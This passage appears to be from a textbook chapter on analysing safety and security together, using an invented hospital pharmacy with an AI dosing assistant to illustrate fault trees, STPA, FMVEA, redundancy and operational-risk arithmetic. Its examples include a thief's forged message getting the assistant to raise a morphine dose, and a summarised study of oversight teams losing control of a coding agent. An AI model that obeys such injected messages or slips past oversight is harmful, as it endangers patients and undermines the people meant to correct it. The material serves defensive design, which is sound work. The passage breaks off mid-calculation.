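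### Fault trees and attack trees

A *fault tree* is a diagram of how small failures can combine into a large one. Engineers at Bell Labs introduced it in 1961 to study a ballistic missile, and security specialists adapted it in the 1990s as the *attack tree*. In both, gates connect basic events, or "leaves", at the bottom to an unwanted event at the top. An AND gate passes an event upwards only if all the events below it happen, while an OR gate does so if at least one of them happens.

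Suppose the top event is that the pharmacy's machine dispenses an overdose. Five basic events matter:

- M: the model misreads a genuine order.
- A: a thief gets a message to the assistant.
- W: the wording of his message makes the model raise the dose.
- H: the pharmacist approves the dose without noticing.
- D: the table contains no dose limit for that drug.

The tree then amounts to

overdose = (M OR (A AND W)) AND H AND D.

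A *cut set* is a group of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is *minimal* if every event in it is needed. This tree has two minimal cut sets, {M, H, D} and {A, W, H, D}. Since H and D appear in both, a complete table of limits or a more attentive pharmacist would help against both accidents and thieves, while a better-trained model might help against only one.

Engineers can also assign numbers to the leaves. If the events are independent, the probability of an AND gate is the product of its inputs' probabilities, and the probability of an OR gate whose two inputs have probabilities p and q is p + q − pq. Probabilities work well for parts that wear out, because past failures predict future ones. Attackers adapt, so attack trees often give each step a cost, a time or a required skill level instead of a failure rate.

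The gates also need different arithmetic for faults and attacks. Suppose two independent faults, with probabilities of 2 and 3 percent, can each cause a leak of patient data. The chance of at least one is 0.02 + 0.03 − 0.0006 = 0.0494, or about 5 percent. Suppose instead that a thief has two ways to steal the same data, with the same chances of success. In an attack tree, he is assumed to pick the better one, so the chance of theft is 3 percent. This is too low if he has time to try both. Stoelinga and colleagues found that all six of the combined methods they examined ignored this difference and could therefore give wrong probabilities.

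To calculate attack time, an AND gate adds the times of its steps and an OR gate takes the shortest time. This rule fails if the same step appears twice in the tree. Stoelinga and colleagues give an abstract example that fits the pharmacy. A thief needs access to both the message system and the dose table. He can get into the message system by guessing a password (3 hours) or stealing a badge (2 hours), and into the dose table by using the stolen badge or bribing a technician (4 hours). Working through the tree gate by gate gives 2 + 2 = 4 hours, but he needs only 2 because the same badge opens both of these seemingly separate barriers.

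The simplest way to combine the two kinds of tree is to attach an attack tree under a leaf of a fault tree. Under D, for example, an analyst could add the steps a thief would take to delete a dose limit. This arrangement can represent an attack that causes a fault, but not a fault that enables an attack, such as a fire alarm unlocking the pharmacy's doors. Other methods mix faults and attacks freely.

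Antagonism is harder to draw because, in a tree with only AND and OR gates, an additional event can never prevent the top event. A locked account makes it harder to dispense but also makes theft less likely. To show both effects, the analyst needs a NOT gate, so that "locked" leads towards one loss and "not locked" towards the other. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) proposes a strict definition, in which two unwanted events are antagonistic if a third event always causes at least one of them. Few practical conflicts meet this definition. For example, when nobody needs to dispense and no thief is present, the account can be locked or unlocked without causing harm.

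Kolb and colleagues compared 14 methods for analysing safety and security together. Several could represent all four relations, but none had introduced a new element for interactions between safety and security or a new way to measure them. Stoelinga and colleagues add that nobody had carried out a large case study. They consider these interactions still poorly understood, and the lack of large case studies may be one reason.

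Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, automated some of the drawing with software that generates combined trees for systems that adjust their own behaviour. They tried it on a drone, which may hit a person because of a damaged rotor, a miscalculation or lost control messages. An attacker can cause the message loss by flooding the drone's network with traffic. The software estimates the likelihood of attacks from public scores that predict whether criminals will exploit a known software flaw. It leaves out profiles of individual attackers, because specialists would have to write these by hand and might get them wrong. Public scores suit ordinary software, but a sentence that fools one hospital's AI assistant may not be in any catalogue of flaws.

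Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, doubt that such probabilities are worth calculating for systems built on language models. A full calculation requires a list of everything that could go wrong, with the frequency and consequence of each, which they consider impractical when an adversary adapts. They recommend design strategies that don't need probabilities, although they expect probabilities to become more useful as data accumulate. A tree is still worth drawing because its minimal cut sets don't depend on the numbers. Tables of failure modes and the analysis of control loops, which the next section covers, can supply events that the person drawing the tree missed.

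### How much a second model helps

Since any model sometimes misreads an order, the hospital might add a second one. Both models read every order, and ordinary software holds the order for a closer look if their doses differ. Suppose each model misreads 1 order in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, both misread the same order with probability

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or once in a million orders. A pharmacy with 1,000 orders a day would wait almost three years for it to happen.

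The mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. Both models may have learned from much the same text and stumble over the same ambiguous abbreviation, or both may rely on the same wrong entry in the patient's record. Engineers call this *common-cause failure*. Suppose a tenth of each model's failures come from causes that affect both. Then the probability that both fail is

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001,

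or about once in 10,000 orders, which means every ten days. The second model still prevents nine out of ten misreadings from getting through, but it does a hundred times worse than the first calculation promised. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared causes, so the hospital would gain little by correcting mistakes that only one of the models makes. Some joint failures will do no harm, because two wrong doses that differ from each other also cause a hold.

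The hospital could easily miss the problem in testing. It should expect only 0.2 joint failures among 2,000 old prescriptions, so the chance of seeing none is about 82 percent. The hospital would therefore learn almost nothing from a clean result about whether the models fail independently.

Neither calculation applies to a thief, who can keep rewording his message until it works. Suppose a message that fools one model also fools the other 80 percent of the time. The second model then stops only one in five of the messages that get past the first. If the thief finds three such messages, and each has a separate 80 percent chance against the second model, his chance of success with at least one is

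1 − 0.2³ = 0.992.

The real figure depends on the models and the type of attack, but the example shows that a measure that helps against accidents can be almost useless against attacks.

An added check helps more when it works differently from the existing ones. Gutfraind and Bier suggest passing a model's inputs and outputs through several filters that work in different ways. The pharmacy's fixed dose limit complements a model well because it doesn't process messages, so their wording can't affect it. The phones in North Carolina also helped because they didn't run the software that had failed.

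Redundancy can also work against the other disciplines. If every order needs an answer from both models, the pharmacy stops whenever either of them does. With each model available 99.6 percent of the time and independent stoppages, the pair is available

0.996 × 0.996 ≈ 0.992

of the time, which doubles the downtime. The hospital could let orders through on one model while the other is down. But then a thief who manages to crash one model has also switched off the comparison. And if the second model comes from another vendor, a second company now receives the patients' data.

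### Conflicts among defences inside a model

Besides the external measures described so far, developers train protections into the model itself. These can interfere with each other in ways that are harder to see.

The early evidence comes from adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs altered to fool it. This makes the model harder to fool, but Song, Shokri and Mittal pointed out in 2019 that it can also weaken privacy. *Amulet* (2025), which presents a software library for testing such effects, reports that adversarial training can make a model more vulnerable to privacy and fairness risks. It distinguishes this side effect from a conflict between two defences, where one makes the other less effective or the combination makes the model less useful.

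Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) suggest in *SoK* that many side effects arise from overfitting, where a model fits its training data too closely, and from memorisation of individual examples. For instance, a defence that makes a model remember particular patients better also gives an attacker more to extract. They fitted earlier findings into this explanation, used it to predict two side effects that nobody had studied, and confirmed both by experiment. These results support the explanation, but two predictions are limited evidence.

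Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, later tested 32 language models with defences against harmful content, unfair bias or leaks of private data. They made 18 of these models by applying six defence methods to three base models, and took the other 14 from the developers of the defences. They measured nine risks, including the wrongful refusal of harmless requests, which in the pharmacy could mean refusing a legitimate order for morphine.

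In 77.1 percent of 166 comparisons, a defence against one risk significantly changed another, usually for the worse. In some cases the other risk more than doubled. Simple tests could miss such increases. A model that seemed safe when asked directly for private data might leak more under a determined attempt to extract them. In four of the cases, researchers also gave models a similar amount of harmless training, and the increases did not appear. This suggests that the defences caused them, rather than further training in general.

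Developers often add defences one after another, as when a vendor first trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and later has to remove somebody's personal data. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied such sequences in six small language models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. They taught the models facts about fictitious authors, so that the models had something to forget, and then applied two defences in a row, each against a different risk. With two defences for each of three risks, this gave 24 ordered pairs per model and 144 in total.

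They measured how much of the first defence's benefit the second one undid. If R₀ is the original risk, R₁ the risk after the first defence and R₂ the same risk after the second, the share undone is

(R₂ − R₁) / (R₀ − R₁).

A share of 1 means that the second defence undid all of the improvement from the first, and a negative share means that it added to that improvement. For example, one small Llama model originally gave harmful answers to about 65 percent of the test's dangerous prompts. Safety training reduced this to 46.7 percent. A second round of training, meant to make the model forget the authors, raised it to about 51 percent, undoing 23 percent of the improvement.

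In 57 of the 144 sequences, the second defence reduced its own target risk but weakened the first defence. These conflicts depended heavily on the order, occurring in 30 of 48 sequences that began with a fairness defence, 18 of 48 that began with safety and 9 of 48 that began with privacy. On a Llama model, one method of forgetting undid 31 percent of the safety training when applied after it, but privacy improved slightly further when the order was reversed. Results also differed within the Gemma family, where forgetting after safety training undid 70 percent of the safety gain on a small model but increased the gain on a larger one.

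Each sequence ran only once, so a repeat might change some of the counts, and the models are much smaller than those a hospital would probably buy. Whatever the exact counts, a vendor that adds a defence should repeat all the earlier tests on the final model, because good results for each defence alone, or for the same two in the opposite order, don't guarantee good results for that model.

### Which conflicts a better design can remove

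In the 2026 results, the conflict between safety training and fairness probably comes from the training method rather than from the goals themselves. Meng and colleagues used two kinds of safety training. One, a form of adversarial training, undid part of an earlier fairness defence in all 12 cases, by 19 to 72 percent. The other, which taught the model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones, weakened the defence in only 5 of 12 cases, and in most of those by less than a fifth.

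Researchers have reduced some of these conflicts. In 2025 Meng and colleagues identified parts of a model that pushed two risks in opposite directions, and kept the defence from changing them directly. In five cases this cancelled between 35 and 196 percent of the unwanted increase in the other risk, and the defence still met its original target. A figure above 100 percent means that the other risk ended up lower than before the defence. The 2026 study used a related technique to reduce conflicts in six sequences. In both studies, the researchers chose the cases they tried to repair, so the techniques may work less well elsewhere.

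Outside the model, a better design often shrinks a conflict without removing it:

| Conflict | A design that eases it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door stops burglars and traps people in a fire | A push bar on the inside | Someone inside can let a burglar in |
| Locking an account stops strangers and delays urgent drugs | An emergency login that opens only urgent drugs and alerts a supervisor | A thief may want exactly those drugs |
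| Encrypted disks protect data and slow repairs | Recovery keys on paper in a safe | The keys are one more thing to steal |
| Quick security updates stop new attacks and spread new faults | Release to small groups first | The first group takes the risk and the last group waits |
| A second model catches misreadings and doubles the downtime | Dispensing by hand when the models are down | Pharmacists work more slowly and lose the comparison |

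A few conflicts are inherent. *Differential privacy* is a training method that adds random noise to limit how much any one person's data can influence a model. Suppose only one patient in the training data ever took a certain pair of drugs together, and he had a dangerous reaction. No training method can both limit the influence of his data and let the model learn much from his reaction. The hospital can still warn the next patient by adding the reaction to a drug reference that the model searches. But that entry reveals that somebody had the reaction, and in a small town people may know who it was.

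## Analysing hazards and threats together

A fault tree shows how events combine to cause a loss, but an analyst has to think of the events first. The overdose tree in the previous section, for example, leaves out an out-of-date blood test. Engineers search for missing events in two main ways. They can start from the losses and ask which decisions would lead to them, or they can go through the components and ask how each might fail. Security specialists have extended both approaches to attacks.

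### Losses, hazards and control

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson has developed since 2004, starts from the losses to be prevented. It treats an accident as a failure of control, meaning that the system was not kept within safe limits. This can happen even when every component works. Dobbe (2022) explains in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that control can come from physical design, company rules, regulation or a workplace culture in which people report problems.

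The analyst begins with the losses. The pharmacy already has four: harm to a patient (L1), disclosure of patient data (L2), an inability to dispense (L3) and theft (L4). The next task is to identify the hazards that could lead to them. Dobbe recommends drawing the system's boundary so that the designers have some control over each hazard. The pharmacy can't make a nurse notice a wrong dose, but it can control what its machine will dispense. Its hazards might be:

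- H1: the machine holds an approved order that is unsafe for the patient (L1).
- H2: a drug is not ready when the patient needs it (L1, L3).
- H3: someone without permission can read a patient's record (L2).
- H4: a controlled drug can leave the cabinet without a genuine prescription (L4).

The analyst then turns each hazard into a constraint, such as "the machine must never hold an approved order that is unsafe for the patient". This constraint is already a requirement, although it doesn't specify how to meet it.

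### The control structure

Next, the analyst draws the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls what. Commands run downwards in the diagram and information runs back up. In words, the pharmacy's looks like this:

| Controller | Control actions | Information it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital managers | Set staffing and rules, choose the version of the model | Monthly error reports and waiting times |
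| Pharmacist | Approves or rejects each order | The proposed order and the patient's name and age |
| Assistant | Proposes a dose | Prescriptions, messages, patient records and stock levels |
| Dispensing machine | Releases the drug | Approved orders and its own stock count |

The patient is at the bottom. Blood tests show how the patient is doing, and the laboratory's results go into the record, where the assistant can read them.

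Dobbe lists four things that a controller needs: a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the process it controls, and a picture of how that process works and what state it is in. Safety engineers call this picture a *process model* (unrelated to a language model). The pharmacist wants to prevent harmful doses, can reject an order and knows how morphine affects the body. But her screen doesn't show the patient's kidney results, and failing kidneys make an ordinary dose of morphine dangerous. Analysts can see this weakness in the diagram before they look for the cause of an overdose.

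The order of the levels can change. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) point out in *From Silos to Systems* that an AI assistant may be under a person's control in one setting and effectively control the person in another, for example when an organisation requires staff to follow its output. The pharmacist formally controls the pharmacy's AI assistant, but when she approves orders without reading them at the end of a busy night, the assistant decides the doses. An analyst should draw both versions, because a safeguard that depends on the pharmacist's attention works only in the first.

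### Four ways to propose a dose unsafely

The analyst now takes each control action and asks when it would create a hazard. A controller can fail to act, act when the action is unsafe, act at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue for too long or stop too soon. For the action "propose a dose", using morphine as the drug, the four forms could be as follows (all the pharmacy figures in this section are invented):

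1. **Not provided:** the assistant proposes nothing for a patient in severe pain who has a valid prescription (H2).
2. **Provided but unsafe:** it proposes 20 mg when failing kidneys have reduced the patient's safe dose to 5 mg (H1).
3. **Wrong time:** it proposes the next dose three hours early, while the last one is still working (H1).
4. **Wrong duration:** it continues to propose daily doses after the doctor has ended the treatment (H1), or stops on the second day of five (H2).

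The last form applies only to actions that continue or repeat, so the analyst has to treat a course of daily proposals as one action. Unnecessary doses can also create an opportunity for theft, because they leave morphine on the ward that nobody expects to use.

Rismani and colleagues describe an unsafe control action in five parts: the controller, the type of error, the action, the circumstances and the hazard. The circumstances are easy to leave out. A proposal of 20 mg may be right for the patient in the next bed, so testing the assistant's proposals against the written prescriptions would not reveal the problem.

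### Accidental, malicious and organisational causes

The last step is to write *loss scenarios*, which explain why an unsafe control action might happen. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) shifts the focus of security analysis from threats to the system structure that lets a vulnerable state arise. Its extension of STPA, called STPA-Sec, keeps the losses, the control structure and the unsafe control actions. When analysts write loss scenarios, they also ask whether somebody could cause the same unsafe action on purpose.

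Take the proposal of 20 mg for the patient whose safe dose is 5 mg. Three different events could lead to it:

- **Accidental:** the laboratory sends a new kidney result in a format that the record system can't read. The system discards it, so the assistant finds only the normal result from two days ago.
- **Malicious:** the record contains the new result, but a thief sends a message from a false ward address. It tells the assistant that the result was a mistake and the patient needs the full dose. He plans to take the tablets on their way to the ward.
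- **Organisational:** to save money, managers have results transferred once a day instead of every hour. Nobody is responsible for the connection between the laboratory and the pharmacy, so nobody asks whether this is safe. The assistant uses a result that is 20 hours old.

In all three cases, the assistant proposes a dose for healthy kidneys, and the pharmacist can't see from her screen that anything is wrong. One requirement can therefore cover all of them:

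*Before the machine releases morphine, ordinary software must find a kidney result less than 12 hours old and check the dose against it. If it can't find one, the pharmacist must phone the ward before approving the order.*

The discarded result and the daily transfer both leave the software without a recent result, so the pharmacist phones the ward. In the thief's case, the software finds the genuine result and rejects the dose, regardless of his message.

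Another requirement covers only the malicious cause:

*The message system must reject any message whose sender it cannot verify.*

This stops the false ward address but does nothing about a discarded result or a slow transfer. It also fails if the thief uses a computer that a nurse has left unlocked, so the hospital still needs the dose check.

The dose check can itself cause delays. Suppose the pharmacy receives 30 morphine orders a night, a third of them have no recent kidney result, and each call takes four minutes. The only pharmacist on duty then spends 40 minutes on the phone, and other patients wait longer for their drugs (H2). After adding a control, the analyst has to put it into the diagram and repeat the analysis.

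### What a control diagram can miss

Some security problems don't lead to a wrong command. A spy who copies the laboratory's results without changing them violates the patients' privacy, but the assistant still proposes the right doses and the machine still dispenses them. An analyst who looks only at control actions could miss the leak, even if L2 is on the list of losses.

According to *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020), researchers developed an earlier method, STPA-SafeSec, partly because the original approaches did not consider security problems that have no effect on safety. STPA-SafeSec adds security constraints and connects the abstract control diagram to real components. In the pharmacy, analysts would trace which cables, servers and accounts carry the kidney results and ask who can read the results at each point.

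STPA now has a formal standard too, SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), known as J3307. Published on 25 March, it defines the terms and steps of an analysis and the documents it should produce. Organisations may use it to meet requirements for security engineering as well as safety, and the listed users include healthcare safety researchers and engineers who keep online maps running. *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025), a presentation at the MIT STAMP Workshop, explains that J3307 covers what an analysis requires, while a companion document, J3187, covers how to do it. A hospital could therefore ask a vendor for an analysis in a standard form, which would be easier to check, but somebody would still have to judge whether the listed causes were the right ones.

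### Adding attacks to a table of failures

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the components upwards. Analysts list the ways each component can fail, the causes and the effects. They then score each failure for severity, likelihood and ease of detection, and use the scores to decide what to fix first. *Failure mode, vulnerabilities and effects analysis* (FMVEA) extends the table to attacks. A row for the pharmacy's message system might look like this:

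| Component | What goes wrong | Vulnerability | Cause | Effect | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message system | It delivers a false message as genuine | It doesn't verify senders | A thief imitates a ward's address | The assistant proposes 20 mg of morphine instead of 5 mg | Reject unverified senders |

The next row might cover a message that arrives late because a server is overloaded. Safety and security specialists can fill in the same table, and a team that already uses FMEA doesn't have to learn a new approach. Working through every component also reveals physical details that a high-level control diagram leaves out, such as a worn sensor that makes the machine miscount tablets. The scores are harder to extend to attacks, because the likelihood of an attack depends on what attackers decide to do. The next section covers this problem.

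The organisational cause does not fit naturally into the table. The connection to the laboratory transfers results once a day because the managers chose that schedule, so no component has failed. An experienced analyst might add a row for "result arrives too late", but only if she already suspects that timing matters.

Combinations are also a problem. The false message does more harm because the pharmacist's screen leaves out kidney results, but the message system and the screen have separate rows. If the pharmacy has 40 components with five failure modes each, the table has 200 rows. Checking every pair would mean considering

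200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900

combinations, and some losses need three failures at once.

*An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) similarly distinguishes methods that start from components, including FMVEA, from methods that start from the whole system. It puts STPA-Sec in the second group with CHASSIS, a method for assessing safety and security harms in information systems. It also reports a comparison of the two on self-driving cars, in which STPA-Sec was stronger on social and organisational causes, while CHASSIS followed the flow of information and focused more on what an attacker might do. The pharmacy could use STPA-Sec to find the slow laboratory transfer and a method like CHASSIS to look for someone copying the results.

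### An experiment with 21 students

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with FMEA and fault trees. Working in three groups of seven, 21 students at the University of Stuttgart analysed the software that controls train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision-warning system, and wrote down the safety requirements they found. Each group used a different method for each system, and no two groups used the same method on the same system. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis.

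| Method | Share of the requirements found | Share of the types of requirement found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23.1% | 30% | 88 minutes |

The differences in findings and time were statistically significant. STPA's developers have suggested that it can take less time than older methods, but for these beginners it took more. With seven people in a group, an analysis took about 13.5 person-hours with STPA, 11 with FMEA and 10 with fault trees. The students using STPA still produced about 10 percent more requirements per minute than those using FMEA:

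(44.3 / 116) / (32.6 / 94) ≈ 1.10.

The first column compares how much each method produced, but it can't show how many dangers every group missed. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call these figures "recall", which normally means the share of everything there is to find. But they divided by the total that the students reported with all three methods, and the three shares add up to 100 percent. The types of requirement are better evidence that STPA found different things rather than just more of them.

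The time limit may also have affected the results. Groups using STPA took an average of 116 minutes out of the two hours available, so some may have had to stop early. Each group combined its findings into one list, so the comparison is based on only three analyses per method. Practised engineers might work faster and find more with any of the methods.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe an earlier case study in which Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes. They found hazards that the aviation industry's usual process had missed, especially ones involving software, people and operations. This result agrees with the experiment, but Leveson invented STPA, and a single case can't show how often the method would do better.

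None of this work tested whether joint analysis finds more than separate analysis. The students looked only for accidents, and the comparison of STPA-Sec with CHASSIS was between two joint methods. The claim that joint analysis finds more therefore rests mainly on examples like the morphine order, where it is easy to see what a specialist in one field might overlook.

### Automatic analysis of a drone

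Software could reduce the effort of joint analysis. Pekaric and colleagues tested SAFT-GT, their program for generating attack-fault trees, on a drone in their laboratory. They drew a fault tree by hand for each of three hazards. The program found 77 known software flaws in the drone's system that could contribute to the hazards, and added possible attacks to the trees. The tree for injuring a person grew from 33 nodes to 1,845.

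The whole process took about 15 minutes of computer time, not counting the work of drawing the original trees. Most of that time was spent searching for known flaws and listing the software on the drone. The large trees are not necessarily thorough, because part of the search matches words in descriptions of flaws and can pick up irrelevant ones. The program also ignores attacks on confidentiality unless they could make the system fail, so in the pharmacy it couldn't help with a spy who only reads records.

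Pekaric and colleagues presented the program to seven researchers at a two-hour workshop. Six considered the overall approach relevant or very relevant, but only one rated it applicable, while the other six were neutral. They rated applicability before hearing how the program combines the trees. None had used the program, and they knew more about safety than security. One said he would be sceptical of the calculated figures because many successful attacks never get recorded. The workshop shows that some experts find the idea worthwhile, but not whether the program finds dangers they would have missed.

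### Hazard analysis of AI systems

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three kinds of AI system. The first is a statistical model that warns Dutch doctors of blood poisoning in premature babies. The second, under development in Canada, learns how much insulin to give each patient with diabetes and delivers it automatically. The third consists of image generators that artists use to plan videos.

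The analysis used nine control diagrams, three for each case. In the case of the premature babies, one hazard was a doctor making a wrong diagnosis. Even if the warning model might show acceptable accuracy when tested alone, a doctor could still trust a false alarm too much or misunderstand a correct one. STPA helps identify these errors because the diagram includes the doctor.

The method's basic steps worked for all three cases, but Rismani and colleagues had to adapt them. They counted losses such as privacy and creativity alongside injury, and allowed a component to be a controller in one diagram and controlled in another. They also added causes that arise when a model changes after its safeguards are in place. In the pharmacy, for instance, the vendor might install a new version of the model that follows instructions in messages more readily than the old one. Lack of communication between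 teams was a common organisational cause, for example between the people who collect training data and those who build a model with it.

These cases show that analysts can use STPA on quite different AI systems. Nobody analysed the same systems with another method, so the cases can't show whether STPA works better. None of the three systems was an AI agent. STPA also describes relationships in terms of commands and feedback, which is a poor fit for some human relationships, such as two doctors reaching a decision together.

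*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a hypothetical AI company's agent, which writes and changes the company's own software. The safeguards in the example are based on public documents from AI developers. The paper identifies six losses, including the loss of human control over the company's software, and eight hazards, including a mismatch between the safeguards and what the agent can actually do.

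Their control structure has an oversight team, a software engineer and the agent. In one unsafe control action, the oversight team stops the agent only after it has produced something harmful. The team might have seen the problem but taken too long to get a decision, or the warning might have been delayed or lost. Neither cause requires a broken component. Something similar happened before the break-in at Hugging Face, when the leaders of OpenAI's July response did not know about the agents' message board but their colleagues did.

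A fault tree could include a late decision, but an analyst looking for broken parts might never add one. With STPA, she would consider it because she has to ask about the timing of every control action. Still, Carlucci and colleagues had no data from inside a company, so they identified ways oversight could fail but did not establish that any developer has these weaknesses. They also chose not to rank the dangers because they had no figures for how often each might occur.

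### Using a language model to find hazards

Most software teams have no safety engineer and little time for hazard analysis. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) suggest that a language model could do much of the routine work while people make the decisions. They tried this approach on an app that recommends hiking trails.

Hong and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help them list 20 groups of people with an interest in the app, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards. They then used it to help merge similar hazards until 50 remained. Generating hazards for all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. They say they would not have thought of some of the hazards without the model, such as the app recommending trails in dangerous conditions.

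Many of the other hazards were less useful. "System does not support user customization" does little more than restate the loss it is supposed to lead to, "lack of personalization". From the 50 hazards, Hong and colleagues chose to work on poor personalisation, the lack of a monitoring dashboard and the lack of a way to withdraw consent. They left out the one about dangerous trails, although it was the most likely to get somebody hurt. This may not matter for the paper, since they aimed only to illustrate the method, but a busy team could easily make the same choice on a real project. When a list takes little effort to produce, most of the work is in reading it and deciding what matters. Hong and colleagues do not report how long that took, and they had no expert's list to show what the model had missed.

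The hospital could use a language model to apply the four questions to every control action and generate possible causes for each answer. The hospital should not rely on the same model that runs the assistant, because a model that tends to accept forged messages as genuine may also fail to identify them as a danger. The analysis would also describe the pharmacy's weaknesses, so the hospital would need to choose the model's provider carefully.

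### How much depends on the analyst

Two careful people can apply STPA to the same system and get different results, because they have to decide which losses count, where the system ends and who controls what. Carlucci and colleagues expect other analysts with the same documents to draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which are meant to make the judgements visible so that others can question them. Their own results also depended partly on language models, which they used to suggest the causes and sort them into groups.

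In Rismani and colleagues' work, one person carried out all three analyses, and the others reviewed them. For the system for premature babies, she relied mainly on a published article and one meeting with the developers, while for the insulin system she met two researchers every month for eight months. A difference between the two sets of hazards could therefore come from the systems or from how much she knew about them. Rismani and colleagues recommend that several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists.

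Comparing lists can also give a rough idea of what everyone missed. Suppose two teams analyse the pharmacy independently. One finds 30 loss scenarios, the other finds 24, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30 scenarios, or 40 percent. If it found the same share of all the scenarios that exist, the total is

24 / 0.4 = 60.

Together the teams found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42, so about 18 would remain undiscovered. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish live in a lake.

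The estimate works only if the teams are about equally likely to find each scenario. Two teams of safety engineers will probably notice the same obvious dangers and miss the same attacks, which makes the estimated total too small. A safety team and a security team look for different things, so their lists may overlap very little, and the calculation could suggest many undiscovered scenarios when there are few. The hospital would get a better estimate from two mixed teams, each with a pharmacist, a safety engineer and a security specialist, although that would roughly double the cost of the analysis.

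## Comparing accidents, attacks and outages as operational risk

An analysis of hazards and threats can leave the hospital with 42 loss scenarios and enough money to deal with ten. Some end in an injury, some in a leak of patient data and some in a closed pharmacy, so they are hard to rank. Operational risk managers put them on one scale by estimating what each would cost the hospital. (All the pharmacy figures in this section are invented.)

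### What counts as an operational loss

The most detailed rules were written for banks. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, an international standard effective from January 2023, uses the broad definition of operational risk given earlier, which ranges from failed processes to external events. (RWA, or risk-weighted assets, helps determine how much capital a bank must hold.) The definition includes legal risk, such as fines, damages and private settlements, but excludes reputational risk and strategic risk, which comes from poor business decisions. A pharmacy that followed these rules would count a settlement with an injured patient, but not the income it loses when other patients hear about the injury and go elsewhere.

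The Committee sorts losses into seven types, which also fit a pharmacy:

| Type of event | Example in the pharmacy |
|---|---|
| Internal fraud | A technician steals opioids |
| External fraud | An outsider hacks the database and steals patient records |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | The dispensing machine crushes a technician's finger |
| Clients, products and business practices | A clerk sends patients' data to the wrong company |
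| Damage to physical assets | A flood ruins the stock |
| Business disruption and system failures | The vendor's servers stop |
| Execution, delivery and process management | Someone types a wrong maximum dose into the table |

A mistake by the assistant could belong to either of two types. The Committee lists "model errors" under the fourth type, among product flaws, and "model / system misoperation" under the seventh, so two careful risk managers could classify the same overdose differently. The total cost is the same either way, which is one advantage of measuring losses in money.

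### How a loss gets into the records

A bank must include an event in its loss data once the net cost reaches €20,000, though national supervisors may raise the threshold to €100,000 for larger banks. The bank records when the event happened, when staff discovered it and when the cost entered the accounts. It also records any money it recovered and what caused the event, with more detail for larger losses.

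Suppose a patient receives a double dose on 3 March and the ward notices on 5 March. The hospital pays lawyers $10,000, settles for $45,000 and gets $5,000 back from its insurer, so the net loss is $50,000. Under the Committee's rules, each amount belongs to the year in which it enters the accounts. For a lawsuit, this happens when the hospital sets money aside for a probable settlement. A dangerous new assistant could therefore have no recorded losses in its first year because nobody has sued yet.

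Losses with the same root cause count as one event. If a wrong entry in the dose table harms twelve patients, the hospital records one large loss instead of twelve smaller ones. It leaves out insurance premiums and the cost of later improvements. A safety engineer would want to know about every near miss, but the hospital leaves those out too, because an overdose that a nurse catches in time costs almost nothing.

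### Frequency, severity and the yearly total

*Frequency* is the number of events in a year and *severity* is the cost of each event. Together they determine the *annual loss distribution*, which gives the probability of every possible yearly total. If N events happen in a year and cost X₁, X₂ and so on, the total is

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N.

Both the number of events and their costs vary, so analysts usually simulate many thousands of years and look at the spread of total annual costs. With fixed costs, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand.

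Take three risks in the pharmacy. Dosing errors that harm a patient happen four times a year on average and cost $50,000 each. Outages happen twice a year and cost $100,000 each. A breach of the whole patient database happens once in 50 years and costs $10 million. The average yearly loss is the same for all three:

4 × 50,000 = 2 × 100,000 = 0.02 × 10,000,000 = $200,000.

If events are independent and arrive at a constant average rate λ, the probability of exactly n events in a year is

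e^(−λ) λⁿ / n!.

The chance of at least one breach in a year is therefore 1 − e^(−0.02), or about 2 percent. The three distributions look very different:

| | Dosing errors | Outages | Data breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Chance of a year without any loss | 2% | 14% | 98% |
| Loss reached or exceeded in about 2% of years | $450,000 | $600,000 | $10 million |
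| Standard deviation | $100,000 | $141,000 | $1.41 million |

It would take 200 dosing errors in one year to cost $10 million, which is practically impossible if the errors are independent. The hospital could pay for dosing errors and outages out of its yearly budget, but a breach might force it to close a ward.

Saving the average amount each year doesn't solve this. If the hospital set aside $200,000 a year for a breach, it would have $2 million after ten years. There is an 18 percent chance of a breach within those ten years, which would leave the hospital at least $8 million short.

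### What the average hides from a designer

Suppose a designer proposes to split the patient database into ten separate stores, so that a thief who gets into one reaches only a tenth of the records. Each breach would then cost $1 million. But each store needs its own logins and connections, and suppose each one has the same 2 percent yearly risk that the single database had. The average loss is

10 × 0.02 × 1,000,000 = $200,000,

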